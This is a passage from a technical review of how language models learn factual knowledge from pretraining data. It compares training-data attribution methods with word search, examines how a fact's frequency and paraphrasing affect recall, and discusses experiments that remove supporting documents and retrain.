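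Only 19% of the top ten sentences ranked by K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. TrackStar did slightly better, but at most 26% of its sentences mentioned both.

The experiment doesn't justify counting all the single-entity sentences as errors, because Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities if that entity was fairly rare. Some of those sentences may have been what the second model was missing. For a fact about Marie Curie, the removed text could have included a sentence about her childhood as well as one naming her birthplace.

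Another part of the result looks more like error, because 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to unit normalisation, which gives a single name a lot of weight when there is little other text around it. Yu and colleagues had suspected the same bias towards short documents. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each of their small models only once, so the percentages might differ in other models or training runs, but normalisation seems to replace errors from long passages with errors from short ones.

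### Does the tail-patch test favour gradient methods?

One objection to the tail-patch evidence is that the test is too close to what gradient methods calculate. A gradient score estimates how one training step on a document will change the loss on the query, and the test takes that step. BM25 doesn't estimate this change, so it might seem certain to do worse.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient dot product is closest to the formula but scored 0.04 points on C4, far below BM25's 0.83. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients raised the score to 1.95.

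Chang and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the division favours passages that affect the query without changing much else, but the tail-patch test doesn't penalise a passage for changing other things. They conclude that the corrections mainly remove noise. Compression is a likely source of that noise, since the error in a compressed dot product grows with the lengths of the two gradients. A long passage with a large gradient can then reach the top of the ranking by chance.

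Word search can also be better than a gradient method at finding passages that affect a model's output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences that it generated. They took one gradient step on each method's first result and measured the size of the change in the sentence's probability, relative to its original value. The average change was 159% for BM25, a word-search method, 3.9% for TrackStar, a gradient method, and 1.6% for a random passage.

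This shows that TrackStar has no guaranteed advantage, but it is weak evidence of how the methods compare on facts. The queries were whole sentences, so BM25 could find passages with very similar wording. The measure counts both rises and falls in probability, and Berdoz and colleagues used TrackStar without its task-specific correction. TrackStar performed so close to random that it may have failed on this model.

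The objection does apply to the labelled sentences. T-REx includes them because they state the fact, whereas TrackStar picks the ten sentences with the highest predicted effect from 19.6 million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sentences stating a fact raise its probability by 0.5 points on average and other sentences by 0.001. Among millions of other sentences, ten could still have effects above 0.5 points. The comparison therefore shows that some sentences have more effect than a typical statement of the fact, but not that the model relies less on such statements overall.

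TrackStar's top ten also includes passages that state the fact, and the published averages combine them with the rest. Scoring the two groups separately would better test how much the passages that don't state the fact influence the answer.

### One more exposure is not the same as removal

Another limit of the tail-patch test is that it measures a document's effect on a model that has finished training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture are separate interventions, so an estimate for one isn't evidence about another. They also point out that data which helped a model form an ability may add little once the model has it.

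Suppose the biography taught the model Curie's birthplace early in training. By the end of training, another step on the biography would do almost nothing because of saturation, while a step on a page about Polish scientists might still strengthen the link between her name and Poland. The page would then get the higher tail-patch score, even if the model had needed the biography and not the page to learn the fact.

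Chang and colleagues' results give some support to this explanation. For facts the model got right, TrackStar's passages had 2.2 times the effect of the labelled sentences (0.69 against 0.32 points). For facts it got wrong, they had only 1.3 times the effect (1.42 against 1.10). A sentence that states the fact is more useful, relative to other text, when the model hasn't yet learned the fact. TrackStar's lead over BM25 was almost the same in both groups, but BM25's top ten included many sentences that don't state the fact. Only retraining without the documents can show which ones the model needed.

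### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights at several points in training. TrackStar's MRR on T-REx rose with model size and training, so its top results included statements of the fact more often. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on text that implies a fact.

That would fit the examples of guessing from names, since a model that has learned where someone died doesn't have to infer it from the name. But the same trend could appear if gradients from better models gave more accurate estimates, even if what the models relied on didn't change. The gap also remained large at 8 billion weights, where TrackStar's passages still had more effect than the labelled sentences.

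Ruis and colleagues' results appear to go the other way. Answers turned up in the top documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions but only 30% of the larger model's. The researchers expected this because the larger model's questions were more obscure. The two models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions, so the overall rates can't show whether size made a difference.

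## How does a fact's frequency affect recall?

Language models are more likely to recall a fact if many training documents express it. A fact's frequency is the number of passages in the corpus that express it. Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus to count these, so researchers usually count passages that mention both the fact's subject and its object instead. For Marie Curie's birthplace, they count passages that mention both Curie and Warsaw.

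### Counting how often a corpus expresses a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made early counts of this kind across whole pretraining corpora in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

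A passage can mention both entities without expressing the fact. "Marie Curie left Warsaw for Paris in 1891" doesn't give her birthplace, but it still adds one to the count for that fact. It also adds one for every other relation between Curie and Warsaw, such as where she went to school, so the method gives all these facts the same frequency.

Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. This matters most for rare facts. If each counted document has a one-in-three chance of answering the question, a fact with a count of three has about a 30% chance of having no supporting document.

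Counts can also be too low. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, count a fact only if both entities appear in the same sentence. They search for alternative names, such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes", but not for pronouns. If a biography names Marie Curie in its first sentence and later reads "She was born in Warsaw", the method misses the fact. Searching for both entities anywhere in a passage would find it, but would also produce more accidental matches.

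Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tried to solve the problems with names and pronouns by labelling the entities in English Wikipedia before training models on it. They combined three sources:

- hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors add by hand
- an entity linker, for names without a hyperlink
- a coreference model, which works out what words such as "she" or "the team" refer to

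LMEnt's corpus has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks, with about 400 million mentions labelled by the entity they refer to. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, for example, the labels show whether "Buffalo" means the Buffalo Bills or the city, and they also connect "the team" to the Bills. A researcher can look up every chunk that mentions an entity and the training step at which the model processed it.

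Gottesman and colleagues compared this index with string matching on 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each result mentioned the entity. As they retrieved more chunks, LMEnt's precision stayed at 97% or above. Precision fell to 84% for searches using the exact main name, and to 27% for searches that ignored capital letters and included aliases. Adding aliases made string matching worse overall, probably because nicknames such as "The Queen City" refer to more than one place.

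These precision figures are for finding single entities, so they don't measure how often text that mentions two entities together states a particular fact about them. LMEnt would still count the sentence about Curie leaving Warsaw. It's also uncertain how much resolving pronouns helps. Removing the coreference labels made little difference in the comparison, but the judge had trouble with chunks that referred to an entity only by a pronoun.

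### How well frequency predicts recall

Kandpal and colleagues found a strong relationship between accuracy and the number of relevant documents, even though their counts were noisy. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions with around 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. Counting only the question's entity or only the answer's entity also predicted accuracy overall, but neither count did so for questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times.

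Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring human accuracy on a set of search-engine questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Because they had the relevant text in front of them, this shows that the questions weren't harder to understand, but it doesn't show that the facts were equally easy to remember. Retraining a model without the relevant documents gave more direct evidence that the documents affect recall.

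The counts were also similar across five public corpora, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A count from one corpus is therefore a reasonable guide to which facts are common in another, which helps researchers study models whose developers don't publish their training data.

Before these counts were available, researchers often used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known a fact's subject was. Gottesman and colleagues compared several such measures on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of chunks mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted their 1-billion-weight model's accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. The same was true for models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

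Models recall common facts far more often than rare ones. LMEnt's models answered 66% of questions about frequent pairs but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions. OLMo-2-1B, which trained on far more text, answered 74% and 13.9%. Its advantage was proportionally much greater on the full set, which consists mostly of rare facts. This may be because a larger corpus contains more statements of facts that are rare in Wikipedia.

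Christoph and colleagues trained eight models of four designs on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested the models with BEAR, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. BEAR turns each possible answer into a full sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and takes the sentence the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The table shows accuracy for facts matched in fewer than 1,024 sentences and for those matched in at least 1,024. The small models have 172 to 247 million weights and the medium ones 355 to 432 million.

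| Design | Rarer facts, small | Rarer facts, medium | Common facts, small | Common facts, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability that a model recalls a fact with $x$ matching sentences:

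$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means the model learns more from each additional sentence. The medium Llama model had the highest value, 0.120. Its curve starts at 12% for a fact with no matching sentences and rises to 34% at 10, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. The starting value is above zero because a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice test and because the matching misses some statements of the fact.

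The curve seems to fit common facts badly. It doesn't reach 85%, the model's measured accuracy on common facts, until about 3 million sentences. Judging from the overall scores, facts with at least 1,024 matches make up only about 3% of the test, so they had little effect on the fit. With so few common facts, the differences between models in the last two columns may be noise.

The two studies seem to disagree about model size. In the table, larger models do better on rarer facts but show no consistent gain on common ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts with at least 100 shared chunks but hardly improved on rarer ones. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies define "rare", since a fact with 500 matches is rare in one and frequent in the other. The tests also differ. Scores on common facts in BEAR are already close to the maximum. PopQA has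 no answer options, so a small improvement on a rare fact may not be enough to produce the right answer.

It's unclear how much scale alone can improve recall of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on them, but that is far larger than any model they tested. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), still describes failures on low-frequency knowledge as persistent, even though scaling has improved average performance.

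### Entities with several names

All of these counts combine an entity's different names, but a model may recall a fact under one name and not another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the main article. Only the subject's name changed between versions of a question. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. The model gave the wrong sport for "José García Castro" but the right one when the question called him "Pepillo II".

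Across 13 models, answers changed less for small spelling differences than for aliases and abbreviations. Nishida and colleagues then counted how often each entity appeared in the training data under any name and how often under the exact name in the question. Because the two counts rise together, the researchers used partial correlations to measure how strongly each count is related to accuracy after accounting for the other.

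| Names in the question | Pythia-12B, all mentions of the entity | Pythia-12B, this name only | OLMo 2 32B, all mentions of the entity | OLMo 2 32B, this name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main names | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| Alternative names | 0.146 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For main names, the frequency of the name added almost nothing to predictions of accuracy once the frequency of the entity was known, but for alternative names, both frequencies mattered. This suggests that what a model learns from text using one name partly carries over to the others. However, the correlations are weak, and even a correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. They are also based on how often the subject is mentioned, not how often the fact is stated.

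### Correct answers that come from an entity's frequency

An entity's frequency can affect a model's answer even if the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, models with 163 million weights tended to choose the country they had seen more often. Here that would be France, which is wrong. This tendency became much weaker when the researchers changed the training text so that countries appeared about equally often, which shows that frequency contributed to it.

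Choosing the more frequent country often gives the right answer because larger countries tend to appear more in text. A test of factual recall could therefore count some of these guesses as knowledge. The models' tendency to choose this way weakened later in training, but they remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights went through a similar early phase in ordinary pretraining.

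### Why rare facts may not accumulate

These results show that frequency matters, but they don't show how a model learns from repeated exposures. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this by adding invented facts to the training data of partly trained OLMo models. (The lead author is not the Chang who led the TrackStar study.) They wrote 120 passages about fictional entities, such as a government on Mars, in three groups. The models saw the first group's passages ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. They saw the second group's passages ten times in different wordings, and the third group's once.

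After every training step, Chang, Park and colleagues measured the log-probability of the words that completed each fact. This log-probability rose soon after the model trained on a passage about the fact, then fell as training continued on other text. Later exposures added to whatever gain remained. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but later training checkpoints didn't gain more than earlier ones.

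The share of the gain that remained, $R$, fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps $t$ since its peak. (The paper calls this a power law, but the fitted relationship is logarithmic.) For one set of passages, $R$ fell by about 0.25 every time $t$ grew tenfold, and the line reached zero after about 100 billion tokens. With about 4 million tokens per step, that is around 24,000 steps:

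$$R(t) = 0.25\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{24{,}000}{t}\right)$$

Half the gain is left after 240 steps, a quarter after 2,400 and none after 24,000.

Suppose a model initially gives a probability of 0.1% to "Warsaw" as Marie Curie's birthplace. Each document that states the fact raises the log-probability of "Warsaw" by 0.5. Each gain then fades separately according to the formula. Training lasts 360,000 steps, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. The table shows values late in training, just before the next exposure.

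| Steps between exposures | Total exposures | Remaining gain in log-probability | Probability of "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1,500 | 5.3 | 19% |
| 2,400 | 150 | 0.43 | 0.15% |
| 24,000 | 15 | 0 | 0.1% |

In the first row, gains from the previous 99 exposures are still present and add up. In the last row, the model has seen the fact 15 times, but each gain disappears before the next exposure, so the gains never accumulate. Training for longer wouldn't help unless the exposures came closer together. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold, and suggest that this threshold explains why models do so badly on rare facts.

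The threshold is a useful idea, but the evidence for its exact value is weak. Chang, Park and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so 24,000 steps is a long extrapolation. Their estimates for the 7-billion-weight model range from about 17,000 to 270,000 steps, depending on the stage of training and the type of test. They also measured how the combined gain from ten exposures faded, while the example applies the same curve to each exposure separately. They measured only probabilities, not whether the model would give the right answer.

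BLOOM-176B's 25% accuracy on questions with only about ten relevant documents is also some evidence against a strict threshold. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, and the entity linker may have missed some documents, but large models probably retain some rare facts.

### Learning and forgetting in real text

LMEnt lets researchers look for the same pattern with real facts. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-weight model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared together between tests. They called a fact learned if the model went from giving no correct answer about it to giving at least one, and forgotten if the reverse happened.

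Both learning and forgetting rose with frequency. The model forgot 5.2% of facts in the most frequent group, those with over 1,000 shared chunks, even though it had just seen them many times. It learned 8% of facts with 1 to 10 shared chunks.

A model can only forget facts it has already learned, so it may forget more common facts simply because it has learned more of them, even if every exposure strengthens a fact. If the percentages are shares of all the facts in a frequency group, they don't show that a common fact is more likely to be forgotten once learned. Some of the changes may also come from answers that were borderline between right and wrong.

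Factors other than frequency also influence when a model learns a fact. The most learning took place in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. The timing also varied by relation, with learning peaking earlier for people's religions than for countries.

How a fact is mentioned may also affect recall. Among facts with more than ten shared chunks, those the model answered correctly had a higher proportion of chunks that named both entities explicitly. The difference was largest for the most common facts. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing pronouns and aliases with full names to test whether explicit mentions cause better recall.

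### Why paraphrases matter as well as the count

Repeating one sentence a hundred times can affect recall differently from stating the same fact in a hundred different ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. They trained models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

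With only one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text but usually couldn't answer the questions. Larger models and longer training didn't fix this. The companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), gives an average accuracy of 9.7% for this version of the data. With five differently worded biographies per person, each with its sentences in random order, accuracy was 96.6%.

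Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' hidden states to find out why. When a model had trained on varied biographies of a person, they could read that person's details from the hidden states at the person's name, but after training on a single biography, the information was spread across the other words. Suppose the only text about Marie Curie gave her birth date before her birthplace. A model could learn to produce "Warsaw" after that whole sequence without connecting it directly to her name, so a question that contained only her name would fail to bring up the answer. Varying the wording and order leaves her name as the most reliable clue to her birthplace.

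A model can also learn to recall facts that were never paraphrased in pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the questions about half the people into the pretraining data instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person. Adding varied biographies for some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one. A document can therefore help a model recall facts about people the document never mentions, by helping the model learn how to store facts about people in general.

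Later work supports the main result. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar findings with 20 million invented people, and say that another group confirmed the results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and calls varied wording crucial for learning facts instead of just memorising text. Two of these three follow-ups use the same kind of artificial biography, so they don't show how much the wording must vary in an ordinary corpus.

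The effect was much smaller in the experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on reworded tests, but the gains from copies faded faster and ended up at a similar level. In the 1-billion-weight model that had trained on about 500 billion tokens, however, the gains from paraphrases faded slightly faster. The effect may have been smaller partly because OLMo had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text, which could have helped in the same way as the celebrities' biographies.

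### What frequency does to tracing

If a fact is so rare that only three passages in a corpus state it, at least seven of any method's top ten results must be passages that don't. This may partly explain why Chang and colleagues found more partial name matches for rarer facts in the TrackStar study. The order in which the model sees passages during training could also matter. If the effect of earlier passages fades, one seen at the end of training may contribute more to the model's answer than an identical one seen near the start. A method that uses only the final weights would give both the same score.

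Common facts can be hard to trace because many documents share the influence. Suppose the documents that state Curie's birthplace together lower the loss on "Warsaw" by 6, with each contributing equally. Each document lowers the loss by 0.6 if there are 10 of them, but by only 0.0006 if there are 10,000. A page about other Polish scientists that lowers the loss by 0.01 would rank below all the supporting documents in the first case and above all of them in the second.

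Word search doesn't have this problem, because a document's BM25 score doesn't fall much when other documents state the same fact. Having more supporting documents also makes it more likely that at least one will rank near the top.

TrackStar returned fewer entailing passages for facts that occurred 10,000 or more times than for moderately frequent facts. Chang and colleagues suggest this is due to saturation and to false "facts", such as the country where "City" is located, whose counts include many irrelevant passages.

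The drop could plausibly come from false facts introduced by string matching or from saturation, and the published results don't show which. Counting linked entities instead of matching strings would remove many of the false facts. If the drop remained, repeating the search with an earlier checkpoint, when the model was still learning some of these facts, could show whether saturation was responsible.

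## Does removing the supporting documents remove the fact?

Documents that state the same fact may each be dispensable even if the model can't recall the fact without the group, as with the biography and the city guide in the toy corpus. Suppose fifty documents state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and a model gives the right answer only if it has trained on at least ten of them. Removing any one document leaves 49, so the model still answers correctly, but it no longer does if all fifty are removed.

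Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the documents in $S$ answers correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of removing a set of documents $A$ from the full corpus $D$ is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus A)$$

The effect of removing a set of documents $A$ is 0 if $A$ contains just one of the fifty documents that support the fact and 1 if it contains all of them, so we can't find the effect of removing a set by adding up the effects of removing each document alone.

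A removal experiment can also mislead when the search misses some supporting documents. Suppose the search finds 80% of a fact's 50 supporting documents, and the ten left in the corpus are enough for the model to answer correctly. The model may still have learned the fact partly from the removed documents. Real models probably change more gradually than in this example, but the same caution applies to every removal experiment that can't guarantee a complete search.

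### Repeating a stretch of pretraining

Pretraining a large model again for every test would take too much compute, so Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated only short stretches. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose developers publish the training data in order. The experiment had four steps:

1. Find the facts that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards.
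2. Search the text between that checkpoint and the previous one for documents that mention both the subject and the object.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones, almost always of exactly the same length.
4. Go back to the earlier checkpoint, train on the altered text and test the facts again.

The facts came from ParaRel, a set of Wikidata triples with prompts such as "The capital city of France is". The model chose each answer from a list of candidates. Each stretch of training lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. The tests covered between 62 and 367 facts.

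When Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents matching a set of facts, accuracy on those facts fell at both model sizes and both points in training they tried. But it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always giving a relation's most common answer, so the models still learned many of the facts without the matching documents.

A harsher version of the experiment replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object. Nadkarni and colleagues report that this suppressed learning completely, but it meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when a document had to mention both. Accuracy on the other ParaRel facts hardly changed, so the altered text doesn't seem to have damaged the model in general. That check may be less sensitive than it looks, because the model hadn't yet learned some of those facts and so couldn't lose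 them.

In another version, the replacement documents expressed the same relation about different entities. For example, documents about other people's birthplaces would replace those about Curie's. Accuracy fell by about as much as with unrelated documents, so the specific pair of names mattered.

Many questions can't be reduced to a pair of names, so for three multiple-choice tests, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25 instead and removed the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. They also moved relevant documents into an earlier stretch of training to see whether the model would learn facts sooner. The table shows accuracy in both experiments. "Unchanged" means repeating the same stretch with its original text.

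| Test | Model | Learned facts, unchanged | Learned facts, documents removed | Later facts, unchanged | Later facts, documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
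| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The models originally answered all the "learned" questions correctly but missed 10% to 22% of them after a repeat training run on identical text. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to noise from spreading the training across many processors. Without the repeat runs, these losses would have looked like effects of removing the documents.

Removing the documents chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy in every case, but it stayed well above the 25% to 28% a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. Adding them raised accuracy in every case, but the highest result was 59.4%. On MMLU and OpenBookQA, the smaller model only reached about what random guessing among four options would give. Documents chosen by an embedding search had smaller effects in both experiments, and in one case adding them slightly lowered accuracy.

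Many of the removed documents didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 judged a sample and found that 9.8% to 61.3% of the documents had enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. These percentages reflect how much irrelevant text the searches returned, but they don't measure how many relevant documents the searches missed, which matters more for explaining why models still recalled facts after the removal.

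The main limitation is that all the text before each stretch stayed the same. A model may already have learned part of a fact from that text, in which case further training on anything might have been enough to bring out the answer. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem in their frequency study by training a model from scratch without the matching documents for a sample of questions. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, this removed 30% of the pretraining data, a change large enough to affect much more than the chosen facts.

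### Removing facts from a Persian corpus

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a much longer period of training. They continued pretraining an English model of 572 million weights on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in. They then repeated this from the same starting point with different sentences missing from the Persian text.

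The test covered 500 facts in Persian, with five possible answers to each question, so random guessing would score 20%. The wrong answers were hard to rule out. For an Iranian person's birthplace, for example, they were other major Iranian cities.

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian, all facts | Accuracy in Persian, facts the model gets wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
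| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Sentences with both subject and object removed | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

Oji and colleagues use the last column to argue that removing sentences with both names leaves too much of the fact behind. If a model gets a fact wrong in English, it is unlikely to have carried the right answer over into Persian. A score of 30.1% therefore suggests the model was still learning the facts from the Persian text. Removing every sentence about the subject lowered the score to 24.4%, about the same as the English model's.

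This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The random removal kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an object, so it kept all the direct evidence for the facts, and it also scored 30.1%. Removing the sentences with both names therefore had no detectable effect on this measure. Each version of the corpus was used for only one training run, and each score is based on only about 240 facts, so the fall from 30.1% to 24.4% is 12 correct answers (71 against 59).

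Across all 500 facts, training on the full Persian corpus raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English model. Removing the sentences with both names undid about a third of that gain, and removing all sentences about the subject undid about two-thirds. Random removal undid none of it, so losing 8% of the text can't explain the result.

Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned facts from passages that spread each fact over several sentences. Their search checked one sentence at a time, so it would leave such passages in the corpus.

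Replacing the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that kept only the name lowered accuracy to 28.0%, further than deleting them did. The order reversed when the test used questions instead of statements, so differences of three or four points between these versions may depend on the wording of the test.

### Removing what attribution methods rank highest

Searching for names removes only text that a person would recognize as relevant. Another way to test which documents a model's recall depends on is to remove those that an attribution method ranks highest, whether or not they state the fact.

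The 2023 TRAK paper tested this on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that fine-tunes a model on Wikipedia sentences. According to Yu and colleagues, BM25 was far better than TRAK at finding the labelled supporting examples, but removing TRAK's top-ranked examples lowered the model's accuracy more than removing BM25's. This was early evidence that the examples a model depends on aren't necessarily the ones that state the fact.

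The 2023 test had two weaknesses. It removed the top 500 examples for every fact, and because different facts can share examples, some methods removed many more in total than others. In Yu and colleagues' runs, this procedure would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 examples, depending on the method. The test also compared each retrained model with a perfect score, although even a model retrained on all the data gets some of the facts wrong.

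Yu and colleagues corrected both problems when they repeated the test in 2026. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, on 1.56 million examples and picked 50 facts that it had learned. These facts had 11,522 labelled supporting examples, so they removed the same number for each method, taking the next-ranked example for each fact in turn. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining examples. Models fine-tuned with nothing removed answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average, and the table shows how far accuracy dropped from that level.

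| Examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Share of labelled examples removed | Drop on other facts with the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top 10 tokens | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top 10 tokens | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
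| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| All labelled supporting examples | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

Removing every labelled supporting example lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model still answered most of the facts correctly. Removing the examples selected by BM25 lowered it by 15 points, but this is not clearly different, since the standard errors are 3 points for the labelled examples and 5 for BM25, with only three retraining runs each. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC lowered accuracy the most, although they included barely a quarter of the labelled examples.

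The log-odds loss, which keeps confidently predicted tokens from losing their influence on the score, made TRAK much more effective. Removing 2,000 examples selected by the published version of TRAK lowered accuracy by 9 points, and removing 11,522 lowered it by 8. With the log-odds loss, the drops were 13 and 40 points. For EK-FAC, the log-odds loss accounted for nearly all the improvement, and selecting the top ten tokens added only about 2 points.

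Part of each drop was not specific to the 50 facts. Yu and colleagues found that a model learns the general pattern of answers for a relation from some of the top-ranked examples. Without enough sentences ending in a birthplace, for instance, it may answer many questions about birthplaces badly. Other facts with the same relations therefore suffered too, while facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points. This can't account for the whole effect, because subtracting the drop on the related facts still leaves 32 points for EK-FAC and 28 for TRAK with the log-odds loss, against 13 for BM25 and 8 for the labelled examples.

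This is good evidence that the better attribution methods find examples that matter to the fine-tuned model and that a search for supporting text would miss. It doesn't show that a model can recall a fact that its training data never states, because mT5 may have partly learned these facts from Wikipedia in pretraining. In that case, removing the statements from the fine-tuning data would have little effect, and removing the examples that showed the model how to answer would do more harm.

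### Why some facts survive

Earlier training probably explains much of the facts' survival on FTRACE-TREX. The planted falsehoods in DATE-LM are a useful comparison because pretraining was unlikely to have taught them. When Jiao and colleagues deleted the examples that gradient cosine ranked highest and fine-tuned their largest model again, the planted answers almost disappeared.

Oji and colleagues' results also suggest that earlier training matters, this time training in another language. After they removed every Persian sentence about the subjects, the model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian when it knew the fact in English and 24.4% when it didn't. If this gap arose only because some facts are easier in both languages, the English model should have shown a similar one, but it scored 27.5% and 24.1%. The Persian training seems to have given the model some access to facts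 it had learned in English, although it still got most of them wrong.

Models can guess correctly more easily when the wrong answers are chosen at random. When Oji and colleagues replaced the hard wrong answers with random ones, accuracy after subject removal rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. A model can rule out a random foreign city as an Iranian person's birthplace without knowing where that person was born.

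The ParaRel test leaves even more room for guessing, because some of its questions contain the answer. For example, it includes the facts that the Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari and that Colchester Community Stadium is owned by Colchester. A model could get these right without having read about the car or the stadium. Nadkarni and colleagues' baseline of always giving the most common answer doesn't account for such guesses, so their figure of 30.7 to 66.5 points probably overstates how many facts the models had learned.

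It's harder to tell how often the searches missed a statement of the fact. In both text-matching studies, removing every mention of an entity had a much larger effect than removing only the text that named both entities. We would expect this if the narrower search missed many statements of the fact. But the broader removal also takes away text from which a model could infer the fact, and text that makes the name familiar enough for a good guess.

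Reading the documents that only the broader search removes would help separate these explanations. A language model could check a sample for paraphrases, pronouns and unusual names, as GPT-5 did for the documents that Nadkarni and colleagues' searches found. If many stated the fact, the next experiment could remove only those and leave the other mentions in place. Facts that the trained model still got right would be more likely to have been inferred, provided that it had not learned them earlier and the test made guessing difficult.

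## Can a model recall a fact that no document states?

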